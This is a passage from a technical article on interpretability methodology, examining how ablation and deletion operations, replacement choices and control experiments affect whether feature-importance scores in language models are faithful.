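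The low values for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to corrupted text. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes in style, so the low values may instead mean that the test has become worse at detecting strange inputs.

The choice of replacement also affected how the attribution methods ranked. For the fine-tuned model, the ranking was similar with all seven replacements. For the instruction-following model, the three editors still gave similar rankings, but the other replacements gave inconsistent ones. The similarity among the editors is encouraging, but they were all trained on the same task in the same way and could share the same faults.

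Leave-one-out scores performed fairly well on the short reviews. To reverse the fine-tuned model's answer, the editors had to change an average of 33% to 37% of the tokens when these were chosen by leave-one-out score, and 44% to 46% when they were chosen at random. These averages count texts that never changed label as 50%. KernelSHAP did no better than random choice, even though it measures the effects of removing words in groups. For the instruction-following model, the leave-one-out average was about 41%, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice.

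Replacing a word with generated text measures something different from deleting it. For example, replacing "gorgeous" with "dreadful" removes evidence for a positive review and adds evidence for a negative one, so the change in score combines both effects. Replacement is good for finding words that can change an answer, but it can't measure how much information the original words supplied. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model, that rewriting long texts takes a lot of computation, and that they tested only classification.

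### Replacing a component's output

The same distinction applies to ablating components inside a model. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the current prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which may make the model act as if it had received a different prompt or put it in a state that never occurred in training.

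To minimize spoofing, they replace the output with this constant:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss over the dataset

Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which here measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's.

Provably, no replacement that ignores the current prompt can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. The optimal constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any additional loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

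They compared the operations on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks, using the "Mary and John" task. The table also shows agreement with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same prompt with different names.

| Operation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this operation's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
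| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual mean | 32% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, this definition attributes about 89% of the loss under zero ablation to spoofing. But it excludes work that a component does identically on every prompt. If a head always signals that a name should come next, a constant can give the same signal, so optimal ablation may assign the head no importance even though the task depends on it.

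Optimal ablation also makes single and joint drops harder to compare, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing. If a researcher tunes new constants for every group, the single and joint experiments use different replacements. The new constants can only reduce the joint loss or leave it unchanged, so any change shifts the measured interaction towards complementarity. Reusing the constants from the single ablations avoids this, but they may not be optimal for the group.

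The choice of operation also affects conclusions about whole circuits. Li and Janson compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits found by search algorithms, ablating every connection outside each circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-found circuit. Under the other operations, circuits with fewer connections had 84% to 85% lower loss than the hand-found circuit. The hand-found circuit therefore seems close to the best for its size under optimal ablation but poor under the other operations.

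*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that this circuit preserved less of the original behaviour under resample ablation than under mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers removed whole components rather than connections. The result also depended on how many prompts they used to calculate the mean. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation required a larger circuit to maintain good performance. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later ones that matter for the task.

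### When zero and mean ablation agree

Some studies report that zero and mean ablation give nearly the same results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, they identified the 1% of units in the residual stream that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated these units together and measured how often the model still assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

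| Model | Correlation between drops under zero and mean ablation |
| --- | --- |
| Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.988–0.999 |
| Gemma | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.541 |

In the five models with high correlations, the mean activations were about 0.0001 or smaller in magnitude, whereas GPT-2's were often significantly different from zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues relate the correlations to this difference. If the mean is almost zero, the two operations insert nearly the same value, so they should agree closely. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of whether the result would hold with a different replacement.

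The paper describes the replacement value as one average over all units and layers. Positive and negative activations cancel in such an average, which may also explain why the value was so small. Using a separate mean for each unit would be a stronger test, because those means could be much further from zero.

The average drops also show why a correlation isn't enough. Switching from zero to mean ablation increased the accuracy drop from 7.61% to 7.88% for selected units and from 1.68% to 5.82% for random units. This reduced the difference between them from 5.93 to 2.06 points. Most of the increase for random units probably comes from Gemma and GPT-2, since the replacement value hardly changed in the other models.

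Li and Subramani ran a stronger comparison, in which mean ablation used a separate mean for each component and position. They ablated groups of components that were important on at least half of a task's examples. Across five models, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. This is good evidence that mostly the same groups matter under both operations. It doesn't show whether the interactions are also the same, because correlations don't reflect differences in scale and the comparison didn't include the drop from each component alone.

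### Strangeness that looks like interaction

Deleting one word usually leaves the input close to the original, but masking half the text produces an input very different from what the model normally processes. Single and joint deletions can therefore give different estimates of a word's importance even if every word contributes a fixed amount of information.

Suppose each of four words contributes 0.2 to the score, and removing words lowers the score further because the altered text is strange. The result depends on how this extra drop grows with k, the number of words removed.

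| Cost of strangeness | Each single drop | Sum of four single drops | Joint drop | Apparent pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Additive |
| 0.05 × k² | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Redundancy |
| 0.5 after any removal | 0.70 | 2.8 | 1.3 | Complementarity |

The second row describes a model that tolerates one gap but not four. The third describes a model that a single mask token disrupts completely, so adding more of them does no further harm. In both cases, the interaction correctly describes the model's scores on these inputs and is misleading only as evidence about how the model combines the information in the words.

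The same problem affects comparisons between leave-one-out scores and surrogates. Part of the interaction that Kang and colleagues measured with coin-toss masks could come from the model's response to broken text, but their results don't show how much.

However, removing more features can make an input less strange. Replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" in Dave's address places Seattle in Florida, but replacing "FL" with "WA" as well makes the address consistent again. Resample ablation can have the same effect inside a model. If two heads carry the same name, replacing one head's output with its output from another prompt creates a conflict, and replacing the second head's output from that same prompt removes it.

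Repeating the single and joint measurements under a second operation can help separate these explanations. A researcher could first mask attention to the words, then replace them with neutral words that fit the sentence, using the same groups and score function each time. If two sentences state the same fact, both operations should show a small drop in score when either sentence is removed and a large drop when both are. If the pattern appears only with attention masks, the model's response to the masks is a likely cause. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, recommend reporting at least two operations and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty.

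The two operations need to disturb the model in different ways. Zero and mean ablation would be a poor pair for the five models with near-zero means, because any artefact would appear under both. For text, it also helps to record the probability the model assigns to each altered input. If removing features together causes a large drop but makes the text no less probable than a single removal does, improbable input is a less likely explanation for the drop.

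Removal operations can disagree even when there is no artefact. In the product example, the interaction changes from 9 to −1 because the replacement values differ, even though the function is exact and no input is out of distribution. A researcher who finds such a difference can report an interaction relative to each replacement, but not a single interaction that belongs to the features alone.

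## Controls that test whether a deletion score is a faithful proxy

A deletion score can stay the same under several removal operations and still misrepresent which features the model uses. This is hard to check on an ordinary prompt because nobody knows which features the model relied on. Researchers therefore build cases where they know which features matter, or compare the high-scoring features with others that should matter less.

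### Models trained on known rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to decide whether a string of symbols follows a grammar in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. In one grammar, the first two symbols must match. In another, every opening bracket, round or square, needs a correctly nested closing bracket of the same type. Each invalid string differed from a valid one by a single symbol. The networks reached 100% accuracy on both training and test strings, which is strong evidence that they had learned the rules.

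A good measure of interaction should therefore give its highest value to the symbols that the rule links. To test this, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's pairings with all the others by this value. A score of 1 means the correct partner always came first, and random values score about 0.5. They also ran the test on English sentences, using a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence is acceptable. For these sentences, they took each word's correct partner to be the word it depends on grammatically, according to an automatic parser.

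| Task and replacement | Joint drop | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching symbols: zero vectors | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Matching symbols: taken from valid strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching symbols: taken from invalid strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets: zero vectors | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brackets: the other bracket type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
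| Brackets: sampled without regard to the rest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Brackets: sampled to fit the rest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| English: zero vectors | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| English: padding tokens | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| English: sampled without regard to the rest | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

On the artificial languages, the choice of replacement usually mattered more than the choice of measure. With zero vectors, none of the three measures reliably found the rule, even though the networks followed it perfectly.

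But the perfect results for the joint drop are puzzling. In the second bracket test, the replacement swaps round and square brackets. Changing the inner pair of `([])` gives `(())`, which is still valid, so the network's score should hardly change. Changing the first two brackets, which aren't a matching pair, gives `[(])`, which is invalid. The paper's formula should therefore give the correct pair the smallest joint drop and rank it last. It ranked first, so the ranking probably used the opposite sign or a different formula.

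The pairwise interaction identifies the correct pair. If a valid string scores 1 and an invalid one scores 0, changing either bracket alone lowers the score by 1 and changing both leaves it unchanged, so I(i, j) is 2. For any other pair, changing both lowers the score by 1, so the interaction is 1.

When a method fails a test like this, the failure can't be explained by the model using something else, but a success is harder to generalise. Sampled replacements worked much better than zero vectors on the bracket strings, but on English sentences the joint drop did no better than chance with sampled words. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. They also caution that RoBERTa may rely on different links from the parser's, so the English results don't settle which method is right.

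### Planted shortcuts and cloned agents

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted known rules in real text by copying some film reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserting special tokens and setting the labels according to those tokens. Under the simplest rule, one token determines the label. Under the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. Under the third, the label depends on the order of two tokens. They added the altered copies to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a special token alone didn't mark a text as artificial.

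Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on new texts with shortcuts, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which confirmed that the first group used the shortcuts. A good importance method should therefore rank the special tokens first. Bastings and colleagues tested gradient methods and LIME on BERT and a BiLSTM. Some popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one method that others had considered too simple worked very well for BERT.

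Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out, which could fail here because of redundancy. If a positive review also contains a "positive" shortcut, the model can still predict the same answer from the review after the special token is deleted. The token's leave-one-out score may therefore be close to zero even though the model was using it. Bastings and colleagues also tried a version in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, and their methods gave very similar results. That version would be a fairer test of leave-one-out because the review and the shortcut support different answers.

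None of the planted rules includes a duplicate. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) examined duplicates by cloning LLM agents, which are separate instances of a language model. Three agents each handled part of a medical question, and a language model graded their combined answer. Each agent is a feature, and v(S) is the grade when only the agents in S contribute.

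Across 50 cases, the leave-one-out and exact Shapley rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.575. When each agent had an identical clone, τ fell to 0.000. In a version with four agents, it fell from 0.443 to 0.000.

This collapse follows from the definition of leave-one-out. If a clone supplies everything the missing agent would have, every leave-one-out score is zero and there is no ranking to compare.

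Switching off a single clone should cause no drop, as with the two identical models described earlier, so the collapse counts against leave-one-out only as a way of sharing credit. The test is also weak evidence for the paper's own attribution method. The reported results for that method are identical with and without clones, so Jiang and colleagues probably did not rerun it on cloned agents.

Duplicating a sentence could also serve as a control for prompts, and it takes little compute. A researcher can repeat a sentence that has a large leave-one-out score, then delete each copy separately and both together. If the original drop came from lost information, deleting one copy should cause only a small drop, while deleting both should cause about as large a drop as before. If deleting either copy still causes a large drop, the model may benefit from the repetition, or the original drop may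 have come from damage to the text.

### Random words as a baseline

Basu and Chakraborty compare the words that a method selects with random words under the same removal operation. Their framework, ICE, works as follows:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the method ranks highest and remove the rest.
2. Calculate how much of the score survives, (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅)), where S is the set of tokens kept.
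3. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Record the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the chosen set beats.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive, 0.72 when only the chosen words remain, and 0.50 when no words remain. The chosen words preserve 79% of the effect. If they beat 46 of 50 random sets, their win rate is 92%, whereas a randomly chosen set would average about 50%.

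Basu and Chakraborty studied seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and LFM2 families. The English tasks were sentiment in short and long reviews, news topics and logical relations between sentences. They ranked tokens by attention weights and by gradients, not by leave-one-out. They removed tokens either by deleting them or by replacing them with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the label.

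Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these rankings "anti-faithful", meaning worse than random. The term is too strong for most of them, because only two were below 40% and the other sixteen may not differ reliably from chance. But a ranking that does no better than chance is still useless as an explanation, and a raw deletion score would not reveal the problem.

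Changing the removal operation sometimes changed the verdict.

| Model, task and ranking method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2, sentence relations, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, sentence relations, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.2, long reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence relations, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

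For Llama-3.2 on sentence relations, attention and gradients score about equally well with deletion, but gradients are 41 points ahead with replacement. Attention's 44-point difference between deletion and replacement is unusually large. Across the 21 attention results on shorter texts, the median difference was 1.7 points.

The random baseline rules out the possibility that any 20% of the words would have done as well. Basu and Chakraborty say that it also cancels the effects of unnatural text, but this holds only if both sets of words leave equally unnatural text behind. A fragment containing only "gorgeous" and "seductive" may affect the model differently from one containing only "a" and "movie". Random sets also contain many words that nobody would expect to matter, so they are easy to beat. Matching the random words by part of speech and position would make the test stricter.

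Win rates can mislead when the altered text breaks the model. In a small test on GPT-2, attention had a win rate of 60% when the selected tokens were deleted, but 13% when they were replaced with placeholders. Basu and Chakraborty explain that masking makes models like GPT-2 produce degenerate outputs. Their formula counts ties as losses, so the win rate may have dropped because masking the chosen words and masking random words gave the same useless result.

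The number of random sets also limits what the test can detect on individual texts. On 500 short reviews classified by BERT, the words LIME chose were significantly better than random for 11.4% of the reviews, compared with 0% for attention, gradients and integrated gradients. The test used 100 random sets for BERT, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the study corrected for multiple testing across all 500 reviews, a method could beat every random set on 49 reviews and still get 0%, because at least 50 reviews would have to reach this minimum before any could count as significant.

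### Matching the controls more closely

Features differ greatly in how active they are, so ablating a random feature may remove much less than ablating the chosen one. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants. Ablating such a feature should lower the logit of its word. They compared each group of these features with an equally large control group from the same autoencoder, matched to within a factor of two in average activation.

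In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, ablating the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls. This rules out activation strength as the main explanation, but the effect could still be a trivial result of geometry. The features point partly in the same direction as their word's own vector in the model, so subtracting them might automatically lower the word's logit. Cho and colleagues therefore also used controls that were equally well aligned with word vectors, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

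Significant effects can still be small. Among the single-word features for ordinary nouns, ablation lowered the logit by an average of only 0.06 and changed it by more than 0.1 for 13% of the features. Among those for numbers, the average drop was 0.52, and 58% passed the 0.1 threshold.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed within twice its original value. To get these predictions, they read the activity at the ablated layer as if it were the model's final layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 31 of 32 layers passed the significance test, yet the word stayed within that limit for 98% of the features. For the two Gemma-2 models, with autoencoders from a different family, it did so for 62% and 71% of the features.

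Cho and colleagues interpret the high figure for Llama as a sign of redundancy. That is possible, but a small drop in the logit would also leave the rank unchanged. Ablating the supposed backup features together with the original feature would help distinguish the two explanations. Llama and Gemma are also different models, so the autoencoders may not explain all of the difference between their figures.

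An effect can be larger than that of matched controls and still be too broad to support the researcher's interpretation. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for features that detect grammatical errors. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, and selected the autoencoder features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences. If these features really detect errors, ablating them should meet three conditions:

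- The ungrammatical sentence becomes more probable, by more than after ablating equally many random features.
- The grammatical sentence hardly changes, and no more than it does with random features.
- The effect is greater on the ungrammatical sentence than on the grammatical one.

They tested six models on 13 grammatical phenomena. Depending on the model, 6 to 13 phenomena met the first condition in at least one layer. At most two met all three conditions in the same layer, and the result was statistically significant for only one, in GPT-2. This table shows the average changes in log-probability for three phenomena in GPT-2, with the changes from ablating random features in brackets.

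| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 (−0.02) | +0.23 (−0.02) |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 (+0.03) | +0.05 (+0.02) |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 (−0.05) | +0.13 (−0.05) |

For subject-verb agreement, ablating the features made grammatical and ungrammatical sentences more probable by almost the same amount. The features therefore seem to affect sentences in general, which a comparison with random features on ungrammatical sentences alone would not have shown.

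The third condition is less reliable than it sounds. Hardy and Padó's formula compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after ablation, not the changes that ablation caused, so it requires the ablated model to favour the ungrammatical sentence on average. Whether it does depends partly on how strongly the model favoured the grammatical sentence before ablation. For determiner-noun agreement, they record a failure even though ablation affected ungrammatical sentences four times as much as grammatical ones. Comparing the changes might have given a less negative result, although most phenomena would still have failed the second condition.

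### Correcting for the cost of any deletion

In the earlier example, either sentence a or sentence b raises the log-probability of the answer by 3, having both adds nothing more, and sentence c adds 1. Suppose the researcher inserts two irrelevant sentences, d and e, and each deleted sentence also lowers the log-probability by 0.3 because it leaves a gap in the text. Matched controls can correct for this effect. The researcher deletes the same number of irrelevant sentences and subtracts the resulting drop from the original one.

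| Deleted | Measured drop | Control | Control drop | Corrected drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.3 | d | 0.3 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | d | 0.3 | 0 |
| c | 1.3 | d | 0.3 | 1 |
| a and b | 3.6 | d and e | 0.6 | 3 |
| a and c | 1.6 | d and e | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the correction, a and b each appear to make a small contribution. With it, the drop from deleting either one alone is zero, as it should be while the other copy remains, and the drop from deleting both is 3. Each control deletion must be the same size as the deletion it corrects. Using d alone as the control for deleting a and b together would leave a corrected drop of 3.3 instead of 3.

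Randomly chosen controls would not work as well, because some of them would include important sentences. The average drop from deleting one of the five sentences is 0.5, and subtracting it would give sentence *a* a score of −0.2, making it look harmful. The average drop across all ten pairs is 1.3, and subtracting that would reduce the joint drop of *a* and *b* to 2.3. Random controls can show whether a choice of sentences is better than chance, but they can't isolate the effect of deletion itself.

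The interaction between a and b is −3 with or without the correction, because a fixed amount of damage per deletion cancels when the joint effect is subtracted from the sum of the single effects. The correction matters if the damage grows faster than the number of deletions. Suppose one deletion does 0.15 of damage and two do 0.6. The measured interaction between a and b is then 0.15 + 0.15 − 3.6 = −3.3, while that of the irrelevant pair is 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.3. Subtracting the irrelevant pair's interaction from that of a and b gives −3 again.

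### Predicting groups that played no part in the scores

Even perfectly corrected single drops may not predict the drop from deleting several features together. In the example, the corrected single drops of a and b sum to 0, but their corrected joint drop is 3. A direct test compares the sum of the single drops with the joint drop over many groups, as held-out R² does for surrogates. Testing only one group isn't enough, because the sum can match the joint drop when interactions within the group cancel.

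The choice of groups determines what the test can find. If a prompt has 100 sentences and two of them state the same fact, a random pair has a 1 in 4,950 chance of being those two. A random group of ten has about a 1 in 110 chance of containing both. Single-deletion scores could therefore correctly predict the effect of deleting nearly every random group and still miss the one redundancy that matters. It makes sense to also test deliberately chosen groups, such as all the passages that a search identifies as copies of a fact.

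Results also depend on group size. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of GPT-2 on German text, gradients had a higher win rate than attention with 10% of the tokens kept (54.5% against 47.2%), but a lower one with 50% kept (42.0% against 66.6%). A method that passes on small groups needs a separate test before anyone uses it to remove half a prompt.

A fair comparison between leave-one-out and a surrogate also requires test deletions unlike those used to compute either method's scores. Leave-one-out uses only single deletions, so any group of two or more meets this requirement for it. A surrogate fitted to prompts with about half their sentences deleted has an advantage on new masks of the same kind. Deleting two to five sentences from the full prompt would be a new kind of deletion for both methods, and is closer to what a person editing a prompt would do.

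### Retraining after removal

Retraining is another way to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher ranks the inputs in every example, removes a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model trained on examples with the same kind of gaps, they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share removed.

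If accuracy falls much more than after random removal, the highly ranked inputs contain information that the task needs. This is a property of the data, and it doesn't show which inputs the original model used. Suppose two words, A and B, each reveal the label, and the original model uses only A. A correct explanation of that model ranks A first. But a new model trained without A can learn to use B, so its accuracy doesn't fall, and the correct explanation would get no credit under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone.

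*GANMEX* (2020), which introduces an attribution method for images, also distinguishes AOPC, which measures a particular model, from ROAR, which measures a series of retrained ones. ROAR is useful for finding which words a dataset makes predictive, but it can't determine which sentence a deployed model used for a particular answer. Retraining a large language model for every ranking would also rarely be affordable.

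Gaps can also carry information. If a ranking method removed the first word from positive reviews and the last word from negative ones, a new model could predict the label from the gap's position. Accuracy would stay high even if the removed words had been important. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, which suggests that its results depend partly on how smooth an importance map is.

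A compromise is to train the model on inputs with random deletions rather than on inputs altered according to a particular ranking. Hase and colleagues proposed this as counterfactual training, and Basu and Chakraborty describe a similar method, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model before testing it. Because the deletions are random, the gaps carry no information about the label. The test still measures the adapted model, which may use different words than the original model does.

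### Judging a score by its own deletions

Many evaluations judge importance scores by deletion. This test is partly circular for leave-one-out. The first step of a deletion curve repeats a measurement that the method has already made, so success at that step shows only that the researcher sorted the scores correctly.

The circularity extends beyond the first step if the score and the test share a removal operation. Suppose a model reacts strongly to a mask token in a certain position, whatever word it replaces. Leave-one-out with mask tokens will rank that position highly, and a deletion curve that uses mask tokens will confirm the ranking. A method that correctly gives the position a low score will look worse. The curve predicts how masks affect the model but provides little evidence about the word's importance.

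Switching to another standard doesn't automatically help. Bastings and colleagues list several that researchers have used as a proxy for the truth, including human judgement, gradients, surrogate models and changes in predicted probability. These standards led to conflicting recommendations about which importance method to use, so Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts instead.

To check a deletion score, researchers can change something between computing it and testing it. They can delete new groups of features to see whether the drops from single deletions add up. Removing features by a second method can reveal whether the model was reacting to what the first method put in their place. Researchers can also change the output they measure, for example by computing importance from log-probabilities and then checking whether deletion changes the answer the model writes.

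When deletion scores are averages over many prompts, the control should also use new prompts. Suppose 100 attention heads have no effect, but random variation between prompts gives each measured average an error of about 0.1 logits. The largest of the 100 measured drops will typically be around 0.25 logits. A researcher who selects that head and reports its drop from the same prompts will seem to have found an important head, even though its expected drop on new prompts is zero.

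Controls can also be circular if researchers choose them by their leave-one-out scores. In the example with five sentences, a, b, d and e each have a measured single drop of 0.3. A researcher looking for two "irrelevant" controls with low scores could choose a and b, whose joint drop is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 from the joint drop of any other pair would give a negative number. Researchers need evidence other than single deletions that a control is irrelevant, so inserting sentences on an unrelated topic is safer than selecting them from the prompt.
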